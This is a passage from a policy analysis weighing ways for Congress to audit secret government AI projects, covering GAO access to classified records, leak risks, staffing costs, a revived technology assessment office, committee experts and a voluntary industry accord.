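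Ministers defended their silence by arguing that publicity would make the Taliban more likely to obtain the list. This was a good reason to avoid a public announcement, but a poor one for keeping the auditor uninformed. The Public Accounts Committee's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) concluded that the ministry could have told the committee's chair and the auditor in confidence but decided not to, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarizes parliamentary documents. A Treasury letter from September 2025, also summarized by Beyond the Vote, confirms that the auditor must receive the information he needs for his opinion on the accounts, even if the public cannot see it. Although the auditor had the right to ask for such information, he did not know what to request.

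A law could require the head of any secret AI project to notify GAO and the named committees within a month of the project's start. It could also require the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the CIA's director to certify each year that they had reported every such project. An official might still hide one, but would have to sign a false statement to do so.

A classified report can't create public pressure, so critics could reasonably question its value. The British auditor's reports on new headquarters for MI5 and MI6 stayed secret from the early 1990s until 2000, when it was too late to save money on either project. According to i-FM's *Audit Office reports on MI5 & MI6 buildings*, the two projects cost £547 million, against initial estimates of £252 million.

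The committees that would read GAO's report also control the project's money. GAO reviewed Space Radar, a satellite program that the Defense Department shared with the intelligence agencies, and warned that its cost and schedule estimates might be too optimistic. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited GAO's concerns when it explained why it was reducing the program's funding. GAO had published at least some of this work, so the case doesn't prove that a fully classified report would have the same effect. Congress could make such a report more likely to have an effect by setting a deadline for the agency to answer each recommendation and requiring a public count of those still open.

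Space Radar is also relevant to the objection that GAO would duplicate the committees' work, because the committee evidently found GAO's findings useful in its own decision. A stronger version of the objection is that inspectors general already audit secret programs from inside. But Frederick Kaiser of the Congressional Research Service told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2008 that the heads of seven departments and agencies, including the Defense Department and the CIA, could stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, though they had to give Congress their reasons.

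### The risk of leaks

All five designs would give more people access to secret information. GAO had no known record of leaks when the Senate examined the issue in 2008, but that doesn't establish whether it could protect a secret AI project.

The safeguards in S. 82 would reduce the risk. The bill would have kept the most sensitive audits inside the audited agency's offices and required GAO to consult the intelligence committees before writing its rules for protecting the information. Under the same arrangement, auditors of an AI project could test the model on the project's own computers and would never need a copy of the weights, which are what a foreign government would most want to steal.

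Keeping outsiders away doesn't prevent leaks by insiders. The official who sent the Afghan spreadsheet meant to share a smaller set of data for a legitimate purpose and did not realize what else the file contained. The ministry took 18 months to discover the breach. In August 2025 it reported 49 data breaches in about four years at the unit that handled Afghan applications. Auditors make mistakes too, but they might have asked why one person could email such a large file outside the ministry.

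The objection that AI specialists change jobs often is harder to answer. An engineer who spent two years auditing the project could then join a company that would profit from knowing how the government trained its model. GAO's good record comes mostly from career auditors, so it is a poor guide to how such an engineer would behave. Congress could restrict where team members work after they leave, but that would deter some of the people GAO most needs.

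### An AI team inside GAO

GAO could set up a team of AI engineers without a new law. According to Brown, it published a technology assessment in 2025 of generative AI, which produces text and images. In 2008, it told the Senate that it had secure facilities and staff cleared for intelligence work. For a secret AI project, GAO would need a team with experience in both AI and classified work.

GAO's budget request for fiscal year 2027 gives an idea of the cost. The requested $860 million comes to about $268,000 for each of 3,210 full-time staff, which covers pay and a share of buildings, computers and support staff. GAO also expects to spend about $50 million from other sources, which raises the average to about $284,000, including about $233,000 in staff costs.

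| Assumption | Average cost per person | Yearly cost of a team of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation only | $268,000 | $10.7 million |
| GAO's total budget | $284,000 | $11.3 million |
| Total budget, with double pay and benefits for half the team | $400,000 | $16.0 million |

The last row is only an illustration, because AI companies may pay some specialists far more than twice what GAO pays its staff. The estimates also leave out extra computing power. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026 received computing credits worth about $400,000 for one short inquiry, and a team that tested a frontier model all year might need many times as much.

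Even so, the cost would be modest. The lowest estimate is a little over 1 percent of GAO's requested appropriation, and the highest is about 3 percent of the $500 million it might cost to train a frontier model. House appropriators, who have already tried to cut GAO's budget, could still block the money.

Hiring may be harder than finding the money. GAO has lost almost 200 employees, and Brown told lawmakers that its Information Technology Group had been "particularly hard hit", according to FedScoop. That group runs GAO's own computers, so the new team could have trouble getting technical support even if GAO found the engineers. The government also restricts clearances for noncitizens, which would rule out many AI researchers. When Kaiser testified in 2008, the CIA and the FBI still did their own background investigations, so an engineer cleared by one agency could face another check at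 a different one.

Skilled investigators who cannot work freely with the evidence may have to rely on an organization's review of itself. After the Afghan breach, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, decided that it could not carry out its own investigation, because of the court order and because much of the material was Secret or Top Secret. Instead, it reviewed the ministry's internal investigation and suggested questions to ask. A GAO team that could not enter the project would have to review the project's own tests in a similar way.

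The team would work best alongside a standing audit. GAO's engineers would gain no new right to intelligence records, but a law ordering them to examine the model would make it much harder for the program office to argue that they had no need to know. If Congress ordered the audit without funding the team, GAO would have to rely on outside experts or on the project's explanations of its own tests.

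### A technology assessment office with a classified division

If Congress reopened the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under the 1972 law, the office would need cleared staff and secure rooms for a classified division. OTA's right to agency information predates the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980, so the executive branch could argue, as it has about GAO, that the 1980 act cut off OTA's access to intelligence. Congress could prevent that dispute by amending the 1972 law to cover intelligence records explicitly.

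Consumer prices have a little more than doubled since 1995, so OTA's last full appropriation of $21.3 million would be roughly $45 million today. That is about four times the basic cost of the GAO team, though OTA also advised Congress on medicine, energy and many other subjects. At GAO's average cost per person, an office with OTA's old staff of about 200 would cost about $54 million. The $6 million the House approved in 2019 would pay for only 22 people at that rate.

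A separate office also has to pay for its own support services. Canada's NSIRA plans to spend about C$21 million in 2026–27, with C$12.3 million going to internal services and C$8.8 million to reviews and complaints, according to its *Future-Oriented Statement of Operations*. A small team would cost less at GAO, which already has lawyers, secure facilities and personnel staff.

The new office would be better suited than GAO to asking whether a planned AI system could do what its sponsors promised. It would be less useful once the project was running, because it would not check each year whether managers had fixed earlier problems. It would probably also be slow to start, as OTA opened more than a year after Congress passed the 1972 law. OTA's full studies then took one to two years, and several generations of AI models may now appear in that time.

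Members of Congress would govern the office, so it would depend on them for both its money and its choice of major studies. OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, which made OTA harder for one party to control than a committee's staff, but the board did not protect OTA when Congress stopped funding it.

### Experts attached to the committees

The committees could get help fastest by hiring a few engineers or bringing in outside scientists who already have clearances. They would not need a new law, and they could use their own subpoena power if officials refused to hand over test results. The intelligence committees also have an undisputed legal claim to be kept informed, so their experts would start with a stronger right to records than GAO has.

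Committees can also commission outside organizations. Kaiser suggested contracting with the National Academy of Public Administration or the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Congress had commissioned the academy in the late 1980s to review the intelligence workforce. An organization that also does research for the Defense Department would have a reason not to offend the department, so a committee would have to check for conflicts of interest before choosing one to judge a secret military project.

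The main weakness of this design is the experts' lack of independence, because a chair can dismiss them or tell them to drop a subject. A committee could reduce the problem by giving them fixed terms and requiring the chair and the ranking member to agree before removing anyone. Committees write their own rules, so a later majority could abandon the arrangement, but it would have to do so openly.

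Three or four experts could tell the committee which promises were technically doubtful, help it write the questions for GAO, and read the classified report when it arrived, but they could not audit a large project by themselves. In the Senate, the findings could reach beyond the Intelligence Committee because it reserves seats for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees.

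### The auditor in the White House accord

AI companies have agreed to a different kind of outside audit. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

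The accord creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company could refuse its auditor a record without breaking the law. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies normally do for their accounts, the auditor will also have a reason to avoid displeasing the client. The accord gives Congress no right to see the findings. GAO reports to Congress and has a statutory right to agency records, though it may lack the technical skill that a well-paid private auditor could offer.

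The accord is an agreement with companies, so it would not cover a model that the government trained itself. If a company trained the model for the government, the company's auditor would still need clearances and the program's permission to examine the classified work.

The companies' external auditors could still help GAO. If a contract for a secret AI project had an audit clause, GAO could ask for the auditor's reports on that work. The company might reply that the reports did not relate directly to the contract. Merck used a similar argument to protect some of its records. Congress could prevent this dispute by requiring any company with a classified AI contract to give GAO its external auditor's findings about the model it supplies.
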